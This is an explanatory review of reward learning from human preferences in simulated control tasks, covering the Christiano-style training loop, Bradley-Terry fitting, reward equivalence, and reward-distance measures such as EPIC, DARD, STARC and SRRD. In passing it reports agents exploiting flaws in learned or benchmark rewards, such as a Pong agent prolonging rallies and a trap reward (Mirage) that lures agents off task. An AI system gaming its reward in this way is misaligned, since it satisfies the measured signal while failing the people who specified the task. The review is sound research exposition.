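# Do Learned Reward Functions Recover What People Intended? Tests and Evidence from Control Tasks

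## How a reward is learned from human judgements, and what would count as success

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. A reward function gives each step of the agent's behaviour a number, and training changes the agent so that the sum of those numbers goes up. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. But a person who cannot write the function can often watch two attempts and tell which is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward function to such comparisons and then trains the agent on it. It is hard to know whether the fitted function captures what the person meant. Much of the evidence comes from simulated robots, where experiments are easy to run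 and the fitted function can be checked against a hand-written reward.

### A walking robot and its reward

In the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a typical task, the agent controls a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The robot has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. The state is the robot's full physical situation at one moment. The agent observes 17 numbers from it: the height and tilt of the torso, the six joint angles, and nine velocities, including forward speed. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque per hinge, and the agent issues a new action every 0.008 seconds. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, unless the robot falls, which is defined as its torso leaving the range of 0.8 to 2.0 metres in height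 or tilting by more than one radian (about 57 degrees).

At the default settings the reward for each step is

r = 1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + … + a₆²)

where v is forward speed in metres per second and a₁ to a₆ are the torques. The constant 1 is a bonus for staying upright. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted: a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.995, which Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one.

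A reward function therefore ranks behaviours, and the ranking is not always obvious from the formula. If we ignore discounting and the tiny torque term, a robot that stands still for the whole episode has a return of 1,000, while one that lunges forward at 3 metres per second and falls after 200 steps has a return of 4 × 200 = 800. Anyone who adopts this reward has decided, knowingly or not, that standing still is better than the fast lunge.

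When outcomes depend partly on chance, behaviours are ranked by their average return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, so a driving style that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 4 and ranks above staying parked. If a crash were worth −200 instead, the three outcomes would keep their order, but the risky style would average −11 and rank below staying parked. A method that learns from comparisons therefore has to infer the sizes of the returns as well as their order.

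### The standard benchmarks

Walker2D is one of several tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. OpenAI distributed them in its Gym library, and Gym's successor, described in *Gymnasium* (2024), still includes them. Their rewards share a pattern, which *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for three of the robots. HalfCheetah's reward is forward progress minus a control penalty, Hopper's adds a bonus for healthy posture, and Humanoid's also subtracts a penalty for contact forces.

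Three other collections recur in this literature. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) gives almost all of its tasks a reward between 0 and 1 per step and episodes of 1,000 steps, so returns on different tasks share one scale. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides recorded behaviour, typically a million steps per task, and simulators for testing what an agent learns from it. For the Gym robots, the recordings come from policies ranging in skill from random to expert. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, report that D4RL is still the default benchmark for learning from fixed data. They regenerated its tasks because the original software was no longer maintained.

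| Task | Collection | What the hand-written reward measures | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | Gym | Staying upright and forward speed, minus a small torque cost | No fixed maximum |
| Cheetah | DeepMind Control Suite | Forward speed divided by 10 m/s, capped at 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Pick and place | Meta-World | Reaching, grasping and placing the object | 0 to 10 |
| AntMaze | D4RL | Whether a four-legged robot has reached the goal | 0 or 1 |

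### The training loop

In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent never sees these rewards. Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form of the procedure, which works as follows on the robot tasks.

1. The agent acts. The current policy controls the robot, and the program records the observations and actions.
2. The program chooses pairs of segments, each 1.5 seconds long. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks side by side, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three networks' predictions varied most. They call this a crude stand-in for asking the most informative question, and on some tasks it did harm.
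3. A rater watches the two clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The average answer took three to five seconds. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment, and the program discards a "can't tell".
4. The program refits the reward networks to the comparisons gathered so far. Each network keeps back about 37 per cent of the data as a check on overfitting, and the learned reward is the average of the three networks after rescaling.
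5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the sum of predicted rewards, and the cycle starts again.

In practice these processes run in parallel. A quarter of the comparisons show behaviour from an untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then falls, reaching half its starting value after two million steps. The agent therefore trains on a reward function that keeps changing. A series of reward functions shaped the finished policy and only the last of them remains, so good behaviour from that policy is weaker evidence for the last reward function than it might seem.

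This is online feedback, in which raters judge what the agent is doing now and the reward function changes in response. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) defines offline feedback as labels on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with the agent trained only after the reward has been fitted. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the beginning, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so the same rally went on for ever.

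"Offline" can also describe the agent's own training. In the Pong experiment, the agent still played the game as it trained, so it could reach situations that no rater had judged. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the reward and the policy offline. They start with ten labelled pairs and use video similarity to extend those labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. They then fit a reward function, use it to score every step in the recordings, and train the policy on the recordings alone. An agent trained this way has fewer opportunities to exploit errors in the learned reward, and therefore to reveal them.

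### From choices to numbers

A rater supplies choices, while the agent needs a number for each step. The bridge is a preference model, an assumed rule that links a person's reward function to the choices the person makes. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of rewards over segment A, without discounting. The probability that the rater prefers A to B is then

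P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose segment A has a return of 3 and segment B has a return of 1. The returns differ by 2, so the model predicts that the rater picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Returns of 103 and 101 would give the same probability. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the overall level of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues shift the learned reward to an average of zero.

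Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A) ]

summed over all comparisons, where μ(A) is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and one half for a tie. In the worked case a rater who picks A adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 2.13. Surprises are expensive, and the fit moves the two returns to make them rarer.

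A careless click can be a surprise of this sort, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. The probability in the worked case becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.84, and it cannot exceed 0.95 however large the gap between two segments. Without this ceiling, one careless answer on an obvious pair could distort the whole fit.

The model also estimates the sizes of the gaps in reward, which the car example called for, from how inconsistently raters choose. If they choose A over B 88 per cent of the time, the formula implies a gap of 2. If they choose A every time, the data show only that A is better, and the fitted gap would grow without limit unless something else constrained it. The method therefore assumes that how often people waver reflects how much worse a crash is than a parked car, which is a strong and contested assumption.

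### Four claims that are easily confused

When a paper reports that a method "recovered the reward", it may mean any of four things.

In the statistical sense, a model is well specified if it contains the process that produced the data. For Bradley-Terry, the rater must choose according to that formula, and the reward network must be able to represent the rater's reward function. Kharyal and colleagues, who work with ratings on a scale instead of comparisons, formally assume the second requirement in their proofs. If a model is well specified in this sense, the right answer is among the candidates, but a particular fit is not guaranteed to find it.

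Another claim is that the learned reward predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Held-out accuracy measures this, but a perfect score is usually unattainable. Even the true reward function would predict the choice in the worked case correctly only 88 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent if some answers are random. The score also depends on which pairs are in the pool, because obvious pairs raise it and close ones lower it, whatever the quality of the reward function.

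Another claim is that the learned reward ranks all behaviours as the person does, including behaviours no rater has seen. Such a reward is well-specified. This is close to what Muslimani and colleagues call reward alignment, the extent to which a reward function preserves human preferences. Matching the person's full ranking requires more than matching their choice of the best behaviour, because two reward functions can share the same optimal policy and still rank everything below it differently. Those differences matter when an agent has to pass through mediocre behaviour before it reaches good behaviour.

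The last claim is that an agent trained on the learned reward behaves as the person wanted. Whether it does depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. A weak algorithm may fail even with a perfect reward function, and an agent may do well with a flawed one if, by chance, it never reaches the situations where the reward is wrong.

An experiment by McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, separates these claims. The agent moves in a small grid of two rooms joined by a doorway and earns reward for staying in the inside room. A program generated the labels by sampling choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward network received each position as a separate input, so it could assign any value to any position. The statistical model was therefore correct by construction. The agent trained during the loop also behaved as intended,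 mostly staying in the inside room.

The ranking was still wrong because few of the recorded segments covered the outside room. Almost nothing constrained the learned reward there, so a single network could give some outside position a higher value than any position inside. McKinney and colleagues then froze the learned reward and computed a near-optimal policy for it directly, which rules out poor policy training as the cause. Some of the new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. Held-out accuracy would have been a poor way to detect this error, because comparisons set aside from the same pool would also have come mostly from the inside room, where the learned reward had plenty of data.

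### Why the benchmark reward is only a stand-in

McKinney and colleagues could call a return "true" because they had written the reward function that produced the labels. When the labels come from a human rater, there is no such function, so most studies use the benchmark reward instead and treat a high score on it as a sign that the agent does what people want.

Researchers have often had to fix these rewards before using them. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from the Gym tasks because a rater watching a clip cannot see torques. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022) removes them for the same reason. Christiano and colleagues also stopped episodes from ending when the robot fell, because an early ending gives the agent information about the task that no rater provided. They used an explicit penalty instead.

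Their written instructions to raters also differ from the benchmark in form. For the walking robot, they put moving its centre to the right first and use height only to break ties. The benchmark sums speed and a bonus for staying upright, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The raters were also told to judge only what they saw in the clip, so they should prefer the lunging robot from the earlier example to the one standing still if the clip stops before the fall. Over the whole episode, the benchmark ranks the standing robot higher.

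People can also want different behaviour from the same robot. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a small test in which two of the researchers each labelled 200 pairs of clips of the same simulated cheetah. One was told to prefer fast running and the other to prefer calm movement with little effort. The agent trained on the first set of labels ran with long, bounding strides, while the agent trained on the second moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. Because there were only two raters and both knew the method well, the test doesn't show how ordinary raters behave. It does show that a benchmark that rewards speed would give the second agent a lower score for doing what its rater asked.

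Some benchmark rewards are designed to help agents learn a task rather than to express its purpose. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the origins of two sets of rewards for the same 50 Meta-World tasks. The original set adapted a single reward for picking up and placing an object, and on some tasks an agent that maximised it would never reach a high success rate. The replacement set was intended partly to let a standard algorithm learn each task within 20 million steps, and its designers added terms to a task's reward until training went well enough. Meta-World therefore scores agents by how often they complete the task rather than by reward.

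Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for using benchmark rewards: real raters are too slow for testing many candidate methods, and nobody has access to a person's reward function to score the results against. Their paper, *B-Pref*, replaces the person with a scripted rater, a program that compares two segments by their benchmark returns. The program answers immediately, and the same benchmark reward is then used to score the finished agent. The practice remains common, and Luu and colleagues follow it in their main simulated experiments.

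A rater that never errs is unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues also wrote flawed ones. One draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, one gives more weight to the end of a segment, one declares ties when the returns are close, and one skips pairs in which both segments are poor. Another picks the better segment and then flips its answer one time in ten, however obvious the choice is. This error is harsher than the random answers Christiano and colleagues assume, because a random answer is still right half the time.

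None of these programs is limited to what a person can see. If two Walker2D clips show identical speed and posture, a scripted rater that uses the unmodified reward and has no tie threshold will still choose between them by their torques. That difference is at most 0.006 per step, and a person would answer "tie". Lee and colleagues grade the locomotion agents by normalised return, which is the agent's benchmark return divided by that of an agent trained directly on the benchmark reward. A score of 1 means that the two agents did equally well on the benchmark reward. Tassa and colleagues note that their humanoid can solve its tasks by running backwards or sideways, so an agent could score 1 on those tasks while running backwards.

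## When two reward functions are equivalent, and how to measure the distance between them

A researcher who uses a scripted rater knows the true reward function and can compare a learned one with it. However, two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still describe the same goal. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's best behaviour. A useful comparison has to ignore differences like this and detect the ones that change behaviour, so it needs a criterion for telling them apart.

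### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of behaviours stays the same. Adding a constant to every step also preserves the ranking if all episodes have the same length, or never end, because every return then changes by the same amount.

If episodes vary in length, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favors longer episodes, and adding a negative one favors shorter episodes. On Walker2D, subtracting 1 at every step lowers the total reward of the robot that stands still for 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 0. The robot that lunges and falls after 200 steps drops only from 800 to 600, so it now scores higher than the one that stands still. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned reward to an average of zero, which was harmless only because their episodes did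 not end early.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. The agent receives a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and pays for moving back down. Over T steps the discounted bonuses and charges for the states in between cancel, and what remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, the part for the final state shrinks to nothing. The part for the initial state does not depend on anything the agent does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the optimal policies are the same as before.

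Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other additive change will, for some reward function and some environment, make every originally optimal policy suboptimal. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount, whatever its physics.

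If episodes never end, adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. For episodes that do end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be 0 in terminal states. The reward added on the step that ends the episode would then have to be c/(1 − γ). For the Walker2D change, at γ = 0.995, this would be a penalty of 200 for falling. The change subtracted the constant without adding that penalty, which is why the ranking changed.

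If the physics is fixed, even more reward functions are equivalent. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Giving both states a reward of 1 produces the same average as giving one a reward of 2 and the other 0, so switching between these rewards doesn't change any policy's expected return. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. It also allows any reward for a step that cannot happen, such as a robot arm jumping across the room.

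### What each kind of data can settle

Some of these ambiguities remain no matter how much data a researcher collects. Skalse and colleagues identify which ones, assuming unlimited data and people whose behavior exactly matches the model.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisy demonstrator takes each action | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
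| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all initial states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | At least positive rescaling and impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves zero and the order of single-step rewards |

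Demonstrations leave much about the reward function undetermined. Econometricians have long faced the same problem when inferring what workers or shoppers want from their choices. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the econometricians' standard model is the same as a common model of noisy demonstrators.

Noisy comparisons of segments identify the reward function better than error-free ones, because under the Bradley-Terry model the sizes of the gaps between returns, as well as their order, can be inferred from how often errors occur. Skalse and colleagues note that error-free comparisons are not enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance.

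This result requires ideal conditions. Every pair must come up many times, the noise must have exactly the assumed form and strength, and some comparisons must be between segments of different lengths, including a single step against no step. But experiments on robots usually compare segments of equal length.

The table also implies that potential shaping can change segment comparisons, though it doesn't change optimal policies. Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and a discount of 0.9, and an agent chooses at each step where to be next. Going from A to B earns a reward of 1, staying at A earns 3, and every step from B earns 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who compares the two steps from A should prefer staying with probability 0.88. Shaping the reward with a potential of 0 at A and 5 at B raises the reward for the step to B to 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 5.5, while staying at A still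 earns 3. With the shaped reward, the model predicts that the rater will prefer the step to B with probability 0.92.

The best policy has not moved. Staying at A for ever has a return of 30 under either reward. Going to B and remaining there has a return of 1 under either, because each later step at B now costs 0.5 and the costs eat up the initial bonus. A one-step clip ends before they fall due. So a learned reward can fail on held-out comparisons and still be a perfectly good training signal. (The conflict belongs to the assumption that people judge a segment by its summed reward; the rival view that they judge it by regret has an identifiability proof of its own.)

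Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also cause problems in another. Skalse and colleagues show that if the data leave S′-redistribution open, as demonstrations do, and the physics changes, the average learned reward can take any value for each state and action that the change affects. A reward learned from demonstrations in a simulator could therefore be correct there but have no guarantee of being correct on a real robot whose joints respond slightly differently.

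### How EPIC measures distance

Ordinary numerical distance is not useful for comparing reward functions. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a reward function with very small values is close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

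Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, so that equivalent rewards are at distance zero. It starts by converting each reward to a canonical form from which shaping has disappeared:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over S, A and S′, which are random draws from chosen distributions over states and actions, with S and S′ drawn independently. The formula takes the reward for the step, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the state where the step ends, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving the state where it begins and the discounted average reward over S, A and S′.

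To see why shaping drops out, write m for the average potential. Shaping adds the following amounts to the four terms, in order:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γm
- γm − γ²m

They sum to zero, so a reward and its shaped copy have the same canonical form.

EPIC then takes a sample of steps, the coverage distribution, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards across it. Correlation ignores positive rescaling and constant shifts. The distance is

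D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The two-state world is a convenient test case for three rewards: the true reward, its shaped copy, and a reward that is wrong because it swaps the values of the two steps from A. All averages weight the states equally.

| Step | True | Shaped | Swapped | Canonical form of true and shaped | Canonical form of swapped |
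|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| A to B | 1 | 5.5 | 3 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Under the true reward, the step from A to B earns 1, the average reward is 0 for leaving B and 2 for leaving A, and the overall average is 1. The canonical value of the step is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.9. The shaped copy gives the same value, 5.5 + 0.9 × (−2.75) − 4.25 − 0.9 × 0.75 = −1.9. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0. Without the canonical form, their correlation would have been 0.60 and the distance 0.45.

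The swapped reward has a correlation of 0.33 with the true reward and a distance of 0.58 from it. An agent that maximised the swapped reward would move back and forth between A and B and get a true return of about 5.3, when it could have got 30 by staying put.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B. The return lost, as R_A measures it, by following π_B is at most

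16K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of the reward. K expresses how well the sampled steps cover the steps the two policies take. If an optimal policy often takes a step that is rare in the sample, K is large, and if the step is missing altogether the bound does not apply. Subject to that condition, the result also holds in environments with different physics.

The bound is very loose. For the swapped reward in the two-state world, it exceeds 500, while no policy that starts at A can lose more than 29. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the loss must go to zero as the distance does.

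A large distance, however, need not mean a large loss. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, so all policies are equally good under any reward. In a less extreme case, two rewards on a small grid are 0.27 apart but share an optimal path. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, the optimal paths differ, because one reward assigns −4 to a cliff beside the short route, which makes it worth taking a detour that reduces the reward by 1. The distance reflects this disagreement, which a test on the grid without slipping would miss.

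### Whether distance predicts the return of a trained agent

To test EPIC in practice, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which the agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. They fitted rewards by four methods, using synthetic data generated from the true reward. Two of the methods were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward to demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. The researchers then trained new agents on each reward, and also trained agents in a second maze with the wall in a different place. They wrote another, deliberately misleading reward by hand, called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does.

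| Reward function | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, random and expert behaviour mixed | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
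| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Distance from the true reward separates the two usable learned rewards from the two useless ones, even in an altered maze where none of them was learned. This is a success, but an easy one, because the two groups differ about tenfold in distance. Distance is less informative for ranking the usable pair. The reward learned from preference comparisons is about twice as far from the true reward as the one learned by regression, yet it produced the better agent in the altered maze.

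The adversarial rewards also show that we can learn little about a reward from an agent trained alongside it. The imitating policies did well in the original maze, with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

The main weakness of the distance is that it can miss errors that the sampled steps don't cover, as Mirage shows. When the steps came from random behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward, and with expert behaviour it was 0.00005. Neither kind of behaviour goes near the trap, but an agent trained on Mirage does, and it fails badly. The distance rose to 0.397 only with the mixture, in which the expert gets the agent past the wall and random actions then take it off course. In the two-state world, likewise, if the sample contains only steps from B, the swapped reward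 has the same canonical values as the true one, and the distance falls from 0.58 to 0.

Gleave and colleagues reply that every black-box test, including training a new agent, is informative only about the steps that occur in the test. That is fair, but training an agent and computing EPIC miss different steps. Training pushes the agent toward high reward, so it tends to reach places like the mirage on its own, while EPIC covers them only if somebody thinks to sample them.

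### Steps that cannot happen

Comparing rewards over a wider range of transitions also has a drawback. EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so computing it requires reward values for physically impossible transitions. A hand-written formula gives sensible values for these, but a neural network's output is close to arbitrary because it was not trained on anything like them.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, measured the effect in a task where the agent reaches a goal while dodging bouncing balls. They fitted a network to a shaped copy of the true reward. Agents trained with the network and agents trained with the shaped reward both had a return of 12.0, but the network's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690, close to the figure for an unrelated reward. When they trained the same kind of network on randomly paired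 states as well, its distance fell to 0.014 and the agents' return hardly changed, which shows that the high distance had come from noise on impossible steps.

Their remedy, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Potential shaping still cancels. The last term can still contain an impossible step, because S″ may not be reachable from S′, but the two states are at least near each other. The fitted network in the bouncing-balls task had a DARD of 0.028.

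On Reacher, a simulated arm, DARD's repair to EPIC reversed the ranking of two learned rewards. Agents trained on the reward learned from preference comparisons had a return of 32.8, while those trained on the reward learned by regression had 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 from the true reward. Under EPIC, the preference reward was closer to the true reward than the regression reward was (distances of 0.165 and 0.182), but under DARD it was farther away (0.064 and 0.050).

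The distances rank the rewards correctly, but the gap between them is small given how much the agents' behaviour differs. In the bouncing-balls task, agents trained on a preference reward with a DARD distance of 0.110 slightly outscored those trained on the true reward, while in another task a distance of 0.064 was associated with losing more than half the return. DARD distances can therefore rank rewards within a task, but they do not provide a threshold for an acceptable reward.

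DARD also mostly compares noise when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as they do when a robot moves very little per time step. In PointMaze, Wulfe and colleagues found a DARD distance of 0.195 for a regression reward whose EPIC distance was 0.015. Making each time step five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. They do not prove any link between DARD and regret.

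### A distance that tracks regret in both directions

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is based on a theorem that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. EPIC and DARD were not designed to remove S′-redistribution, and in the STARC paper Skalse and colleagues show the problems this causes.

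The EPIC distance between two rewards can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the best policy under one is the worst under the other. This can happen when the rewards are exact opposites on every possible step but share enormous rewards for impossible steps, which dominate the correlation. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds in this case, but only because the enormous rewards also inflate ‖R_A‖. EPIC can also give a positive distance to rewards that rank policies identically. If a single action in a single state earns all the reward, policies rank by how often they take it, however the reward is split between the states it leads to, yet EPIC gives two different splits a positive distance.

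A STARC distance removes all three differences. One version picks any fixed policy, such as random action, and works out V(s), the return that policy expects from each state. It then replaces the reward for each state and action by the average, over possible next states, of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

This is potential shaping with V as the potential, followed by averaging. Dividing the result by its overall size removes the scale, and the last step is to take an ordinary numerical distance between the two rescaled rewards. In the two-state world, where the agent can move anywhere, the shaping step gives the same canonical values as EPIC. The two methods give different values when some moves are impossible or depend on chance.

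Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is what they call sound. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R₁. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that does not depend on the rewards. The left side is what the agent loses, under R₁, by moving from π₁ to a policy that R₂ likes at least as well. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, a more meaningful yardstick than the size of numbers that may belong to impossible steps. The inequality covers any pair of policies, so it applies to half-trained agents, which EPIC's original bound does not.

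STARC distances are also complete, meaning that for any two reward functions, some pair of policies has a loss of at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the functions, measured on the same scale. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. They show that the constants exist but give no general values for them, so a distance of 0.1 does not translate directly into a percentage of return.

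In simulations on small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the same norms. The STARC distance was clearly better in this setting, where the researchers could compute everything exactly, but random rewards may not err the way learned ones do.

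The distance is harder to measure on robot tasks such as Reacher, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples. The scale runs from 0 for identical rewards to 2 for opposite ones. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, came out at 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the negative of the true reward at 1.71. These estimates are in the right order but too high, probably because sampling noise can only add to a distance. Someone who measured 0.9 for a learned reward on this task therefore could not tell whether it was equivalent to the true one.

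### Steps missing from the data

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of states. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those moves, and even some of these may be missing from the data. EPIC's usual estimate adds up the rewards in the data but divides by the number there would be if none were missing, so gaps distort the averages and shaping no longer cancels.

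They show this with eight states and 1,000 random choices of potential. The canonical value of a given step should be the same for every potential. Its standard deviation was 0 with all the steps present, 2.84 with a third of them missing, and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

An alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the next states that actually follow in the data. That alone would not remove all the shaping, so the formula has four more average-reward terms, chosen to cancel the leftover potentials. Two of these terms can still need unrecorded steps, but some of the steps they need are certain to be in the sample. SRRD requires more computation than EPIC.

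Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC on similar grounds. Calculating V is iterative and can take as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. They report that SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising when two reward functions, inferred from behaviour, came from the same agent. This is evidence that SRRD is robust to gaps, but less direct evidence that its distance predicts how a newly trained agent will behave.

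| Distance | What it repairs in EPIC | What it needs | Proved link to lost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | – | Sampled states, actions and steps | Upper bound, relative to the size of the reward |
| DARD | Reliance on impossible steps | A model of the environment | None |
| STARC | Blindness to S′-redistribution | Sampled next states and the value of a fixed policy | Upper and lower bounds, relative to the range of returns |
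| SRRD | Errors from missing steps | Recorded steps | Loss goes to zero as the distance does |

### The need for a known true reward

All of these distances compare two functions, so measuring how close a learned reward is to what people intended requires the intended reward as a function too. If a researcher uses a benchmark reward instead, any mismatch between the benchmark and what people intended distorts the distance. For example, the simulated cheetah's rater wanted calm movement, so a learned reward that captured this perfectly would be far from a benchmark that rewards speed.

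Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to fit a proxy reward to a very large set of human judgements and measure other rewards against it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, a reward within 0.10 of the proxy is within 0.15 of the true reward. But someone still has to show that the proxy is that close to the true reward, which is the original problem.

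They also suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and putting more trust in large groups because several methods or datasets led to similar rewards. Such agreement is some evidence when the sources are independent, but much weaker evidence when all the methods learn from the same recordings. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, a second method fitted to the same segments would have had just as little information about the outside room.

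## Checking a reward function against a person's own rankings

Several tests need only a person's judgements of which behaviour is better, so unlike EPIC and the other distances, they can be used when the true reward is unknown.

### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

Held-out accuracy tests only how well a learned reward predicts the same raters' choices between other segments from the same pool, so a policy trained on a high-scoring reward can still behave badly.

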